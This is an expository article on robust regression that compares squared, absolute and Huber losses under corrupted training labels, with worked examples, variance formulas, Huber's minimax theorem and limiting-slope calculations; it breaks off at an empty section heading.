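# Huber, squared and absolute losses when the training data are corrupted

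## The three losses, the corrupted training set and the two test errors

Regression is the task of learning from examples a rule that predicts a number, such as the price of a house from its size and location. Each example consists of an input and a label, the number that the rule should predict for that input. The rule is usually chosen from a family of candidates by finding the one with the lowest total loss on the examples, where the loss is a formula that assigns a penalty to each prediction error. Labels are often wrong because clerks drop decimal points, sensors fail, or test results end up in the wrong patient's file. The choice of loss strongly affects how much wrong labels distort the rule, and robust regression is the part of statistics that tries to keep this distortion small.

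Minimizing the squared loss gives ordinary least squares, the default method for two centuries. The absolute loss is even older and is less sensitive to extreme labels. The Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is quadratic for small errors, like the squared loss, and linear for large ones, like the absolute loss. *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (Zhou, Venkataramanan and Zou, 2026) describes regression with the Huber loss as a standard robust alternative to least squares for data with outliers or heavy-tailed noise.

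### The losses and their score functions

The residual r of an example is its label minus the model's prediction. Each loss depends on r alone, and its derivative is the score function ψ:

- Squared loss: r²/2, with ψ(r) = r.
- Absolute loss: |r|, with ψ(r) = 1 for positive r and −1 for negative r.
- Huber loss: r²/2 as long as |r| ≤ a, and a|r| − a²/2 beyond that. Its score is r as long as |r| ≤ a, and a or −a beyond.

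The number a is the Huber scale, in the same units as the label. Subtracting a²/2 makes the parabola and the straight line meet at |r| = a, where they also have the same slope, so the curve has no kink. The absolute loss has a kink at zero. All three losses are convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one.

The score function matters more than the loss itself for understanding outliers. Suppose the model is a single constant θ, fitted to labels y₁, …, yₙ. At the minimum of the total loss the derivative with respect to θ is zero, which gives

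ψ(y₁ − θ) + ψ(y₂ − θ) + … + ψ(yₙ − θ) = 0.

The estimate θ balances the pulls of the labels. Labels above θ pull it up, labels below pull it down, and ψ sets the strength of each pull. Under the squared loss the pull grows in proportion to the label's distance from θ, without limit, but under the Huber loss it stops growing at a. Statisticians call any estimate that minimises a sum of losses an M-estimator, short for "maximum-likelihood-type", because maximum likelihood is a special case. Gaussian noise leads to the squared loss, and double-exponential noise leads to the absolute loss.

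### Ten numbers, one of them wrong

A surveyor measures the same distance ten times and gets, in metres, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 and 10.0. The last value is entered in the file as 100. The nine correct values average exactly 10.0.

The squared loss gives the mean of all ten measurements, 19.0, which is not close to any of them. Under this loss, each measurement pulls on the fit in proportion to its distance from it, so the bad measurement, 81 above the fit, balances all nine good ones, which are each about 9 below.

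Minimizing the absolute loss gives the median. Each number's loss changes at a rate of 1 as the fit moves, however far away the number is, so the total loss is smallest when five numbers lie on each side of the fit. Any value between 10.0 and 10.1 meets this condition, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint, 10.05.

With a = 1, the Huber loss is smallest at the θ where the residuals, each limited to between −1 and 1, add up to zero. The nine good numbers all lie within 1 of the fit, so their residuals are unchanged and add up to 90 − 9θ. The bad number lies far above the fit, so its residual is limited to 1. Solving 90 − 9θ + 1 = 0 gives θ = 91/9, or about 10.11.

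| Loss | Fitted constant | Residual of the bad number | Its pull | Fit if the bad number were 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 19.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 109.0 |
| Absolute | 10.05 | 89.95 | 1 | 10.05 |
| Huber, a = 1 | 10.11 | 89.89 | 1 | 10.11 |

Both robust losses still use the bad number. Under the absolute loss, it pulls on the fit as hard as each of the other nine numbers. Under the Huber loss with a = 1, it pulls harder than any single good number, because the largest good residual is only about 0.5. Under either loss, its pull would not increase if it were even further off.

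The same calculation gives a Huber fit of 10 + a/9 for any scale a between 0.45 and 81. At a = 81 the fit reaches the mean, 19.0, because the bad number falls within the quadratic part and the Huber loss has become the squared loss for this data set. At a = 0.45 the fit is 10.05, the midpoint median. It stays there at smaller scales because the lowest good number, 9.6, also pulls at the limit and cancels the bad one, and the other eight lie evenly around 10.05.

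More measurements of the same quality would not reduce the shift. A thousand numbers with a hundred of them mistyped as 100 give the same 10.11, because the shift depends on the share of bad numbers and on a, not on the number of measurements. Bad numbers scattered evenly above and below the truth would cancel out. As the data grow without limit, this fit approaches a constant that Zhou and colleagues call the "Huber mean". For lopsided data, this constant generally differs from both the ordinary mean and the median.

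Another way to read the Huber loss makes its kinship with the other two plain. Split each residual into an ordinary error and a gross error v, charge half the square of the ordinary part and a per unit of the gross part, and choose the cheapest split:

Huber loss of r = the minimum over v of (r − v)²/2 + a|v|.

When |r| ≤ a, the optimal v is 0. For larger residuals, the optimal v leaves a remainder of size a; for the mistyped 100, with a = 1, v is 88.89. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026), which concerns learning a system's law of motion from its recorded path, uses an auxiliary variable of this kind to explain the two limits. When a is large, the penalty on gross errors is so high that v stays at zero, which gives least squares. When a is small, v is nearly the whole residual, which gives the absolute-loss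 fit. The second limit requires dividing the Huber loss by a, because the loss itself tends to zero as a does, while the divided loss tends to |r|.

Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), studied the one-constant problem for normally distributed data with some contamination, and found estimators between the mean and the median that are the most robust in a worst-case sense. He built on John Tukey's 1960 paper on sampling from contaminated distributions. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards Huber's work as the founding paper of the field because it gave the first comprehensive mathematical definition of an approximately right statistical model. Work on robust regression followed in the decade after Huber's paper.

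### From one constant to many weights

In linear regression the input is a list x of d numbers, and the model has one weight for each of them, collected in a list w. The prediction is x·w/√d: multiply each input number by its weight, add up, and divide by √d so that predictions keep the same typical size when d is large. Fitting the model means minimising

the sum over all n examples of loss(yᵢ − xᵢ·w/√d), plus (λ/2)‖w‖²,

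where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The last term is the ridge penalty. It draws all weights towards zero, more strongly the larger λ is. Shrinkage of this kind is a cost when data are plentiful and usually a gain when they are scarce, because a model with many weights and few examples otherwise fits the noise. The balance of forces carries over from the one-constant case. Example i pushes the weights along its own input xᵢ with strength ψ(rᵢ), and the penalty pushes back with strength λ.

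The minimum has an explicit formula with the squared loss, but the other two losses need an iterative search. Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023) ran such a search for the Huber loss in the simulations for *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, and used the same program with a = 0.001 for the absolute loss. When a is small, the Huber loss is close to a times the absolute loss, so the penalty must also be multiplied by a. An absolute-loss fit with penalty λ is the limit of Huber fits with penalty aλ as a goes to 0.

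The problem's difficulty depends less on the number of examples n than on the sample ratio α = n/d, the number of examples per weight. Two thousand examples are ample for 20 weights (α = 100) but scarce for 1,000 (α = 2). If α is below 1 and there is no penalty, the model can generally reproduce every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Classical statistics keeps d fixed and lets n grow, so α goes to infinity and the random error vanishes. In the high-dimensional theory, n and d grow together at a fixed α, and some random error always remains. For plain least squares with ordinary noise of variance Δ, a formula in Zhou and colleagues, rescaled to inputs of variance 1, gives a mean squared error per weight of Δ/(α − 1) for α above 1. This error is Δ/9 at α = 10 and Δ at α = 2, and it grows without bound as α falls to 1.

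In the high-dimensional limit, the test error of a fit converges to a single value, even though the training data are random. That value depends only on α, the loss, the penalty and the few numbers that describe the labels. The losses can therefore be compared exactly, without bounds that may be loose.

### How the labels go wrong

Vilucchio and colleagues assume that a true linear function exists, with weights w*, and write y* = x·w*/√d for its noiseless value. Each training label then comes from one of two processes:

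- with probability 1 − ε, y = y* + noise of variance Δ_IN;
- with probability ε, y = βy* + noise of variance Δ_OUT.

Both kinds of noise are Gaussian with mean zero. The person fitting the model sees only x and y, and the corrupted examples are not marked. The inputs and the true weights are independent standard Gaussians, which gives y* a variance of 1. Noise with a variance of 5 therefore has five times the variance of the signal.

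The outlier slope β sets how much of the true signal a corrupted label retains. Suppose the labels are blood pressures, measured as deviations from the population average, and most come from a calibrated clinic device but some come from a wrist cuff. The cuff readings are centered on the right value, so β = 1, but they scatter widely around it, so Δ_OUT is large. If the corrupted labels are instead results that a clerk filed under the wrong patient, they are other people's blood pressures and have no relation to the input, so β = 0.

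Misfiled labels are also hard to spot. They are correct readings for other people, so as a group they have the same spread as the correct labels, which corresponds to Δ_OUT = 1 + Δ_IN in the model. A misfiled label looks suspicious only when compared with its input. Slopes can also exceed 1. For example, a temperature change recorded in Fahrenheit degrees among Celsius ones has β = 1.8.

An "outlier" here is any label that comes from the second process, whatever its size. Under the formulas, the second process can be less noisy than the first or supply most of the data, and Vilucchio and colleagues examine one case where both are true (ε = 0.6, Δ_IN = 1, Δ_OUT = 0.5).

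They trace the model to a 1968 paper by George Box and George Tiao on a Bayesian treatment of outliers. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) list that paper among several that use a mixture of normal distributions, the simplest kind of outlier model. Huber's contamination model is more general in one respect, because a share ε of the errors follows some unknown distribution H, while the remaining 1 − ε follows the normal distribution (*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, 2025). Specifying H as Gaussian makes exact formulas possible. But Huber's model adds the unusual error to the true value (the case β = 1), so it doesn't cover the misfiled patient.

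Work on "Gaussian universality" indicates that many real data sets behave like Gaussian data in such problems, so the assumption of Gaussian inputs is less restrictive than it seems. A more serious limit is that the corruption is random and affects only the labels, which excludes errors in the inputs and an adversary who chooses the labels to do damage.

### Two ways to score a fit

A fitted model has two test errors. The corrupted-test error is its mean squared error in predicting new labels generated by the same two processes as the training labels. The clean-function error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the noiseless values y*. For inputs of this kind, the clean-function error equals ‖w − w*‖²/d, the mean squared error of the weights.

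If β = 1, a model that does better on one test also does better on the other. Every new label is then y* plus noise that no model can predict, so the corrupted-test error is the clean-function error plus a constant, the average noise variance (1 − ε)Δ_IN + εΔ_OUT.

For any other slope the two tests favour different models. Given an input, the average new label is (1 − ε)y* + εβy*, and the best prediction under squared error is that average. So the corrupted-test error is lowest for a rescaled copy of the true function, with weights (1 − ε + εβ)w*. Its lowest possible value is

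ε(1 − ε)(1 − β)² + (1 − ε)Δ_IN + εΔ_OUT.

The table below shows how three simple models score when ε = 0.3, β = 0, Δ_IN = 1 and Δ_OUT = 5. The excess in the last column is the corrupted-test error minus that lowest value.

| Weights of the model | Clean-function error | Corrupted-test error | Excess corrupted-test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| w*, the true function | 0 | 2.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 w* | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0 |
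| 0, always predicting zero | 1 | 2.90 | 0.49 |

The true function does worse than a copy of it shrunk by 30 per cent. Unpredictable noise makes up most of every figure in the third column, so even a model that has learned nothing appears to do reasonably well there. This is the reason for working with the excess.

Which error matters to a practitioner depends on what the predictions are for. A hospital that wants to forecast next month's entries in its own record system, including the mistakes, needs a low corrupted-test error. A doctor deciding on treatment needs a low clean-function error, because the doctor wants the patient's actual blood pressure. So does a researcher who wants w* in order to read the weights as effects of diet or age. *Asymptotic Characterisation of the Performance of Robust Linear Regression* (2024), the published version of the Vilucchio paper, makes a similar distinction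 between predicting well on data like the training set and recovering the parameters that generated the data.

The choice of test error affects how λ and a should be set. The usual method is to hold out part of the data and keep the values that predict it best. If the held-out part is corrupted like the rest, this minimises the corrupted-test error, whichever error the user meant to minimise. Minimising the clean-function error requires a validation set without outliers. Ordinary noise in that set does no harm, since it adds the same amount to every model's score. But someone has to check the labels first, which often hasn't happened.

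### The best possible error

The benchmark for these scores is the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error that any method can reach when given full information about how the data are generated. Here that information includes ε, β, both variances and the distribution of the true weights, but not the weights themselves or which labels are corrupted. For the clean function, the optimal method averages all possible weight vectors, each in proportion to its probability given the training data. For corrupted test labels, it multiplies that average by 1 − ε + εβ, the same factor as before.

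Vilucchio and colleagues call a fitting method consistent when its error approaches the Bayes-optimal error as α goes to infinity. This means the error on the clean function and the excess error on corrupted test data both fall to zero if the method is consistent on both tests. For the Bayes-optimal method, they fall at rate 1/α, so ten times as many examples per weight eventually cut them to about a tenth. A method can be consistent on one test but not the other, as a fit that settled on 0.7 w* in the table would be.

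The benchmark also represents a rival approach to robustness. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, argued that the emphasis on special robust estimators was a mistake, and that statisticians should keep the classical methods and include the bad data in the model. The Bayes-optimal method does this with a model that is exactly right. A Huber fit needs only a scale and a penalty, and the gap between its error and the benchmark's is the extra error from not knowing the rest of the model.

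## How outliers add to the variance of each fit

Suppose the corrupted labels are only noisier than the rest, like the wrist-cuff readings, so β = 1 and the extra noise is as likely to raise a label as to lower it. With unlimited data, all three losses lead to the true function, because the pulls from labels above and below it cancel whatever the shape of ψ. The losses differ only in how widely a fit to finite data scatters around the true function. When there are many examples per weight, the asymptotic variance measures this scatter.

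### The variance formula

Take the one-constant problem again, with a true value of 0, so that each label is pure noise e. The fit θ makes the sum of all ψ(eᵢ − θ) zero. With many labels θ is close to 0, and moving the fit from 0 to θ changes each pull by about −θψ′(eᵢ), where ψ′ is the slope of the score function. The balance therefore becomes

sum of ψ(eᵢ) ≈ θ × sum of ψ′(eᵢ).

The left side is the net pull that the noise happens to exert on a fit placed exactly at the truth. The sum on the right is the stiffness of the fit, the rate at which the net pull changes as θ moves. Solving for θ gives a variance of V/n, with

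V = E[ψ(e)²] / (E[ψ′(e)])²,

where E is the average over the noise. The numerator grows when individual labels pull hard, and the denominator grows when many labels hold the fit in place.

For the squared loss ψ′ is 1 everywhere, so V is the variance of the noise. For the Huber loss ψ′ is 1 up to a and 0 beyond, so E[ψ′] is the share of labels whose noise is smaller than a in size. An outlier beyond a increases V because it contributes a² to the average E[ψ²] and nothing to E[ψ′]. For the absolute loss ψ always has size 1, and its only slope comes from its jump at zero, which contributes 2f(0) to E[ψ′], where f is the probability density of the noise. This gives V = 1/(4f(0)²), so the variance of a median depends only on the density of the noise at zero. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) proves the general formula for symmetric noise and a symmetric convex loss, and treats the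 median separately because its score function has no derivative at zero.

The same V applies to regression. *Robust Regression in R* (Fox and Weisberg, 2018) gives the covariance of the fitted weights as V times a matrix that depends only on the inputs. Changing the loss therefore changes the variance of every weight by the same factor. For standard Gaussian inputs and no ridge penalty, the clean-function error is about V/α when α is large. With β = 1, the excess corrupted-test error is the same.

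### The price of robustness on clean data

The efficiency of an estimator is the lowest variance attainable for the given noise divided by the estimator's variance. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, the lowest variance is 1, which the mean attains. The density of this noise at zero is 1/√(2π), so the absolute loss has V = π/2, or about 1.57. Its efficiency is therefore 2/π, or about 64 per cent, which means that the median of 100 clean labels is about as accurate as the mean of 64.

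The Huber loss lies in between. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) gives its variance on clean Gaussian noise in closed form:

V = [1 − 2aφ(a) + 2(a² − 1)Φ(−a)] / [1 − 2Φ(−a)]².

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−a) is the probability of a value below −a. The variance falls steadily from π/2 at a = 0 to 1 as a grows. At a = 1.345 the numerator is 0.710, and 82.1 per cent of the noise lies within the quadratic part, so V = 0.710/0.821² = 1.05. The efficiency is therefore 95 per cent, which is the usual reason for choosing this scale. If the data contain no outliers, the loss of precision is equivalent to discarding about one label in twenty.

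### One mixture by hand

In the next example, 90 per cent of the noise comes from a Gaussian with variance 1 and 10 per cent from a Gaussian with variance 9. John Tukey studied such mixtures in his 1960 paper. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) considers the amount of contamination realistic but its spread too small.

For the squared loss, V is the overall variance, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.80.

For the absolute loss, the density at zero is 0.9 × 0.3989 + 0.1 × 0.1330 = 0.3723. The outliers add little to it because they are spread three times as thinly. The variance is therefore V = 1/(4 × 0.3723²) = 1.80, almost the same as for the squared loss.

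For the Huber loss with a = 1.345, both averages are needed:

| | Inliers | Outliers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared pull, E[ψ²] | 0.710 | 1.386 | 0.778 |
| Share within a, E[ψ′] | 0.821 | 0.346 | 0.774 |

For the Huber loss, V = 0.778/0.774² = 1.30. The outliers account for half of the mean squared pull under the squared loss (0.9 of 1.8) but only 18 per cent under the Huber loss. At 100 examples per weight, the clean-function error is about 0.018 for the squared and absolute losses and about 0.013 for the Huber loss.

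Hampel puts the efficiency of the mean at about 70 per cent for this mixture, which implies that the lowest attainable variance is near 1.26. The Huber fit is within about 3 per cent of that, even though its scale was chosen for clean data. Someone who could identify and delete every outlier would get 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so most of the Huber fit's remaining excess variance comes from not knowing which labels are bad. Hampel also ranks the mean below the median, but the formula gives them nearly equal variances, 1.800 for the mean and 1.803 for the median. The median has the lower variance once ε slightly exceeds 10 per cent.

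### When the choice of loss matters

The next table repeats the calculation for other mixtures. The inlier variance is 1 throughout.

| Outlier fraction | Outlier variance | V, squared | V, absolute | V, Huber (a = 1.345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 1.07 |
| 1% | 9 | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.08 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.99 | 1.60 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 4 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| 5% | 9 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.17 |
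| 5% | 100 | 5.95 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| 20% | 9 | 2.60 | 2.09 | 1.60 |
| 20% | 100 | 20.80 | 2.34 | 1.96 |

Without outliers, the absolute-loss fit has a variance 57 per cent higher than the squared-loss fit, so outliers must inflate the squared-loss variance by more than that before the absolute loss has the lower variance. This happens at an outlier fraction ε of 0.6 per cent when the outlier variance is 100, at 2.7 per cent when it is 25, and at 10 per cent when it is 9. It never happens when the outlier variance is below about 4.9. At an outlier variance of 9, the squared loss has the lower variance again once ε exceeds 81 per cent, because the noise is then nearly Gaussian again, with a larger variance.

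The Huber loss improves little on the squared loss when outliers are rare or mild. If 1 per cent of labels are outliers with variance 4, the Huber fit at the standard scale of a = 1.345 has a slightly higher variance than least squares, 1.07 against 1.03. The best scale for that mixture is about 2.6, which lowers the variance only to 1.023. With 5 per cent of such outliers, a = 1.345 reduces the variance by less than 2 per cent relative to least squares. But if 1 per cent of labels have variance 100, the variance of least squares doubles, while that of the Huber fit barely changes.

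We can judge which rows of the table resemble real data from figures that Hampel collected from practitioners: about 10 per cent "wild shots" in engineering data, 8 to 12 per cent gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical records, and 5 per cent certain plus 2 per cent suspected errors in seismogram readings. Another contributor found nothing wrong in a set of about 3,000 industrial data points, but regarded it as exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of values are usually wrong. These figures are anecdotes from the 1960s and early 1970s, and they give the frequency of errors but not their size, which the table shows matters at least as much. Even careful measurements without obvious outliers tend to have somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. For error distributions that Harold Jeffreys fitted to nine long series of observations, Hampel puts the efficiency of the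 mean at 80 to 93 per cent.

### Huber's minimax theorem

These comparisons assume that the outlier distribution is known, but Huber's theorem of 1964 does not. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe the problem as a game. A statistician chooses a score function ψ, and then an opponent chooses any symmetric outlier distribution in Huber's contamination model, where the inliers have a variance of 1. The statistician's goal is to minimize the largest variance V that the opponent can cause.

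Under the squared loss the largest payment is infinite, since nature can make the outlier variance as large as it likes. Under a Huber loss it is finite. No outlier can add more than a² to the squared pulls, and none can reduce the stiffness below what the inliers alone provide. Nature reaches both limits by placing every outlier beyond a. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), a set of course notes, splits the resulting worst case into two parts:

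worst V = V_clean/(1 − ε) + [ε/(1 − ε)²] × (a/p)²,

where V_clean is the variance on clean Gaussian noise and p is the share of that noise within a. A larger a lowers the first part and raises the second. At ε = 0.1 and a = 1.14, for example, the parts are 1.20 and 0.29, and their sum of 1.49 is the lowest that any a can achieve.

Huber proved more than this. No other score function, of whatever shape, has a lower worst case than the Huber score with the best a. The proof rests on the least favourable distribution, the noise that gives even a well-informed statistician the most trouble. Its density is (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| up to a, and beyond that

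(1 − ε)φ(a) × e^(−a(|x| − a)).

The worst-case noise density is Gaussian in the middle and falls off exponentially in the tails. Its negative logarithm is the Huber loss plus a constant, so the Huber fit is the maximum-likelihood fit for this noise, and no other score function gives a lower asymptotic variance. Changing the distribution of the outliers cannot increase the Huber fit's variance, because they all already lie beyond the threshold a. The Huber fit therefore has the smallest worst-case variance.

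The tails are much thinner than Huber had expected. Heavier tails would do no more harm to a Huber fit, because the loss caps the pull of each outlier. But a statistician who knew that the outliers were that extreme could switch to a score function that ignores distant labels. This would not work for outliers that blend into the edge of the good data.

The best a follows from the requirement that the probabilities of the least favourable distribution add up to 1:

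2φ(a)/a − 2Φ(−a) = ε/(1 − ε).

The left side of the equation decreases as a increases, so the equation has exactly one solution for each ε. At that solution, the worst-case variance is 1/[(1 − ε)p]. *Connections between Semiparametrics and Robustness* (2013) gives the worst-case variance for the absolute loss as π/[2(1 − ε)²].

| Outlier fraction ε | Best a | Worst V, Huber | Worst V, absolute | Efficiency of this Huber fit on clean noise |
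|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 99% |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 96% |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.94 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.86 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 88% |
| 40% | 0.55 | 4.00 | 4.36 | 81% |

The best Huber threshold a grows without limit as the outlier fraction ε approaches zero, where the fit becomes the mean, and shrinks to zero as ε approaches 1, where the fit becomes the median. For an outlier fraction of 20 per cent, the best a is 0.862 to three decimals, which is the default in the software that R Documentation's *Huber's least favourable distribution* describes. The popular value of 1.345 is the minimax choice for an outlier fraction of about 5.8 per cent.

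Few people know the fraction of outliers, ε, but a wrong guess raises the worst-case variance of the Huber fit only a little. If a statistician chooses the scale for 5 per cent of outliers and the data contain 20 per cent, the worst-case variance is 2.18, compared with 2.05 for the best scale. With 10 per cent of outliers, the standard scale of 1.345 gives 1.50, compared with 1.49 for the best scale.

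Frank Hampel derived the same family of score functions by minimizing variance on clean data subject to a limit on the influence of any single label. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* shows that the two problems are mathematically equivalent, yet calls Huber's "just a nice mathematical elaboration", partly because Huber's game allows only symmetric outliers. The equivalence makes the dispute less important in practice, since a user who finds the game artificial can justify the same loss by Hampel's argument.

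### What the theorem assumes

The values of a in the table are multiples of the inliers' standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the best scale for 10 per cent of outliers is 2.28. The theorem applies when this standard deviation is known, but the user has to estimate it from the contaminated data. Bing Li and Ruben Zamar solved the minimax problem for an unknown standard deviation in 1991.

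The guarantee also assumes that there are many observations per parameter. Donoho and Montanari proved that when there are few, the worst-case variance can be infinite for every choice of a.

The most restrictive assumption is symmetry around the true value. Misfiled labels violate it, because for a patient with high blood pressure they are centred on the population average rather than the patient's own value. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, tested the case where all outliers lie on one side. They drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian data with a true value of 0, placed the outliers at 4, and computed a 95 per cent confidence interval from each Huber fit with a = 1.345. With 10 per cent outliers, the intervals contained the true value in 91 per cent of samples of size 20, but in only 39 per cent of samples of size 200. With 20 per cent outliers and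 samples of size 200, almost none did. Larger samples gave narrower intervals, as the variance formula predicts, but these were centred around the wrong value and so missed the true one more often.

Fraiman and colleagues then looked for the score function that gives the shortest intervals with reliable coverage when outliers may lie anywhere. It is again almost exactly a Huber score, but its scale, a, depends on the sample size. For 95 per cent intervals and 10 per cent of outliers, the best a is 0.79 with 20 observations and 0.34 with 500, compared with 1.14 in the symmetric game. As the sample grows, the variance shrinks but the bias does not, so the best a falls and the estimator moves closer to the median, which has the smallest worst-case bias.

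## What each loss learns from unlimited corrupted data

One-sided outliers bias a Huber fit by an amount that more data cannot reduce. In regression, the same kind of bias arises whenever the outlier slope β differs from 1, even if the labels as a whole look symmetric. For example, misfiled blood pressures (β = 0) are mostly too low for patients with high pressure and too high for patients with low pressure, so they pull every prediction towards the average.

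As the sample ratio α grows, the fit converges to cw*, a multiple of the true weights w*. The limiting slope c depends on the loss and the corruption, and the clean-function error converges to (1 − c)².

### Why only the length of the fit can be wrong

The limit is a multiple of w* because the inputs are Gaussian and the losses are convex. Any candidate weights can be split into a part along w* and a part at right angles to it, which splits the prediction into cy* and a remainder u. Because the inputs are Gaussian, u is independent of y*. It is also independent of the label, because both kinds of label depend on the input only through y*. The remainder therefore acts as mean-zero noise added to the prediction. Adding such noise to the argument of a convex function never lowers the function's average, so removing u never increases the average loss.

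Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), proved a much more general result. The label may depend on the inputs in any way, as long as it does so through a single linear combination of them. Any fit that minimises a convex loss finds that combination up to a constant factor, provided that the average loss has a proper minimum and the inputs have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian. Li and Duan were concerned with analysts who assume the wrong formula for the link between inputs and label. Fitting a straight line to a mixture of good and misfiled labels is a mistake of this type.

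In the high-dimensional model, Vilucchio and colleagues proved that the angle between the fitted and true weights goes to zero as α grows, for any ridge penalty λ and Huber scale a. A fit to unlimited corrupted data therefore gets the relative sizes of the effects right but their absolute sizes wrong. If age has twice the effect of diet, the fit gives age twice the weight of diet, and it ranks patients in the right order.

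The argument fails if the corruption depends on the input in some other way, for instance if one department misfiles more results than the rest. The spread of ordinary noise can also matter. Zhou and colleagues show that when the noise is skewed and its spread depends on a second combination of the inputs, the Huber fit tilts towards that combination, while the least-squares fit does not.

### The equation for the limiting slope

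Since each example pushes the weights along its own input, its push in the direction of w* is proportional to y*ψ(r). Without a penalty, the fit settles where these pushes average to zero:

E[y*ψ(r)] = 0.

At the weights cw*, the residual is (1 − c)y* + noise for a clean label and (β − c)y* + noise for a corrupted one. Stein's lemma states that E[z g(z)] = E[g′(z)] for a standard Gaussian z and any reasonably smooth function g. With z = y*, the lemma gives an average push of (1 − c) times the average of ψ′ for a clean label and (β − c) times the average of ψ′ for a corrupted one.

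For the Huber loss the average of ψ′ is the probability that a residual lies within a, which we write as P_IN for clean labels and P_OUT for corrupted ones. The balance becomes

(1 − ε)(1 − c)P_IN = ε(c − β)P_OUT.

The left side is the pull of the clean labels towards slope 1, and the right side is the pull of the corrupted labels towards slope β. Both kinds of residual are Gaussian, with variances

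- s_IN² = Δ_IN + (1 − c)² for clean labels,
- s_OUT² = Δ_OUT + (c − β)² for corrupted labels,

so P_IN = 2Φ(a/s_IN) − 1 and P_OUT = 2Φ(a/s_OUT) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Vilucchio and colleagues reach the same equation by a longer route, as the large-α limit of the six equations that describe the fit at any α.

The solution is easier to read in the form

c = 1 − ε_a(1 − β), with ε_a = εP_OUT / [(1 − ε)P_IN + εP_OUT].

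Here ε_a is the share of outliers among the labels whose residuals lie within a. For the squared loss every residual counts as within a, so ε_a = ε and

c = 1 − ε(1 − β).

This value does not depend on either noise variance. A robust loss has less bias than the squared loss to the extent that outliers are rarer near the fit than in the data as a whole.

For the absolute loss, let a go to zero. The probability that a Gaussian residual falls in a very narrow band around zero is proportional to 1/s, so the balance becomes

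(1 − ε)(1 − c)/s_IN = ε(c − β)/s_OUT.

For the two robust losses, c also appears inside s_IN and s_OUT, so we have to find it iteratively. We guess c, compute the two probabilities, use them to get a new c, and repeat. A few rounds are usually enough.

### Thirty per cent of labels unrelated to the input

Take ε = 0.3, β = 0, Δ_IN = 1 and Δ_OUT = 5, the values that served earlier to compare three simple models. For the Huber loss with a = 1, guess c = 0.83. The residual variances are then 1 + 0.17² = 1.03 and 5 + 0.83² = 5.69. About 67.6 per cent of the clean residuals lie within 1 of the fit, but only 32.5 per cent of the corrupted ones do. The share of outliers near the fit is therefore

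ε_a = 0.3 × 0.325 / (0.7 × 0.676 + 0.3 × 0.325) = 0.171,

and c = 0.829, which agrees with the guess.

| Loss | Share of outliers near the fit | Limiting slope c | Clean-function error | Excess corrupted-test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 30% | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Huber, a = 1 | 17.1% | 0.829 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Absolute | 15.4% | 0.846 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

The robust losses cut the clean-function error to between a quarter and a third of the least-squares value but do not remove it. Vilucchio and colleagues simulated this case with 200 weights and averaged over 1,000 data sets. Even when they tuned each loss for the clean function, the error of all three levelled off as α grew, while the Bayes-optimal error kept falling.

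How much a robust loss helps depends on how far the corrupted labels scatter. Only the outlier variance changes in the next table.

| Outlier variance | c, squared | c, Huber (a = 1) | c, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.687 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.829 | 0.846 |
| 25 | 0.700 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.953 | 0.959 |

Extreme outliers cause little bias under a robust loss, because few of them land near the fit. The bias that remains even with unlimited data comes from corrupted labels of ordinary size. Extreme outliers increase the variance of a least-squares fit more than any other kind of corruption.

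Noise in the clean labels also affects what a robust loss learns. Suppose a clerk misfiles 10 per cent of results, so that β = 0 and Δ_OUT = 1 + Δ_IN. Least squares gives c = 0.9 whatever the noise. The absolute loss gives 0.938 if the clean noise variance is 1, and 0.964 if it is 0.25. If the clean labels contain no noise, it gives exactly 1, because every clean label then pulls the estimate towards 1 and the clean labels are in the majority. A robust loss distinguishes clean labels from corrupted ones only by the size of their residuals, and noise in the clean labels makes that difference less clear.

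In the example with 30 per cent outliers, the slope of the Huber fit lies between the slopes of the absolute and squared fits for every scale a. The ratio P_OUT/P_IN rises steadily with a, from s_IN/s_OUT at a = 0 towards 1, so the absolute loss has the smallest bias in the Huber family and the squared loss the largest. This agrees with Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, who found that smaller scales were best for large samples.

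### No convex loss is free of the bias

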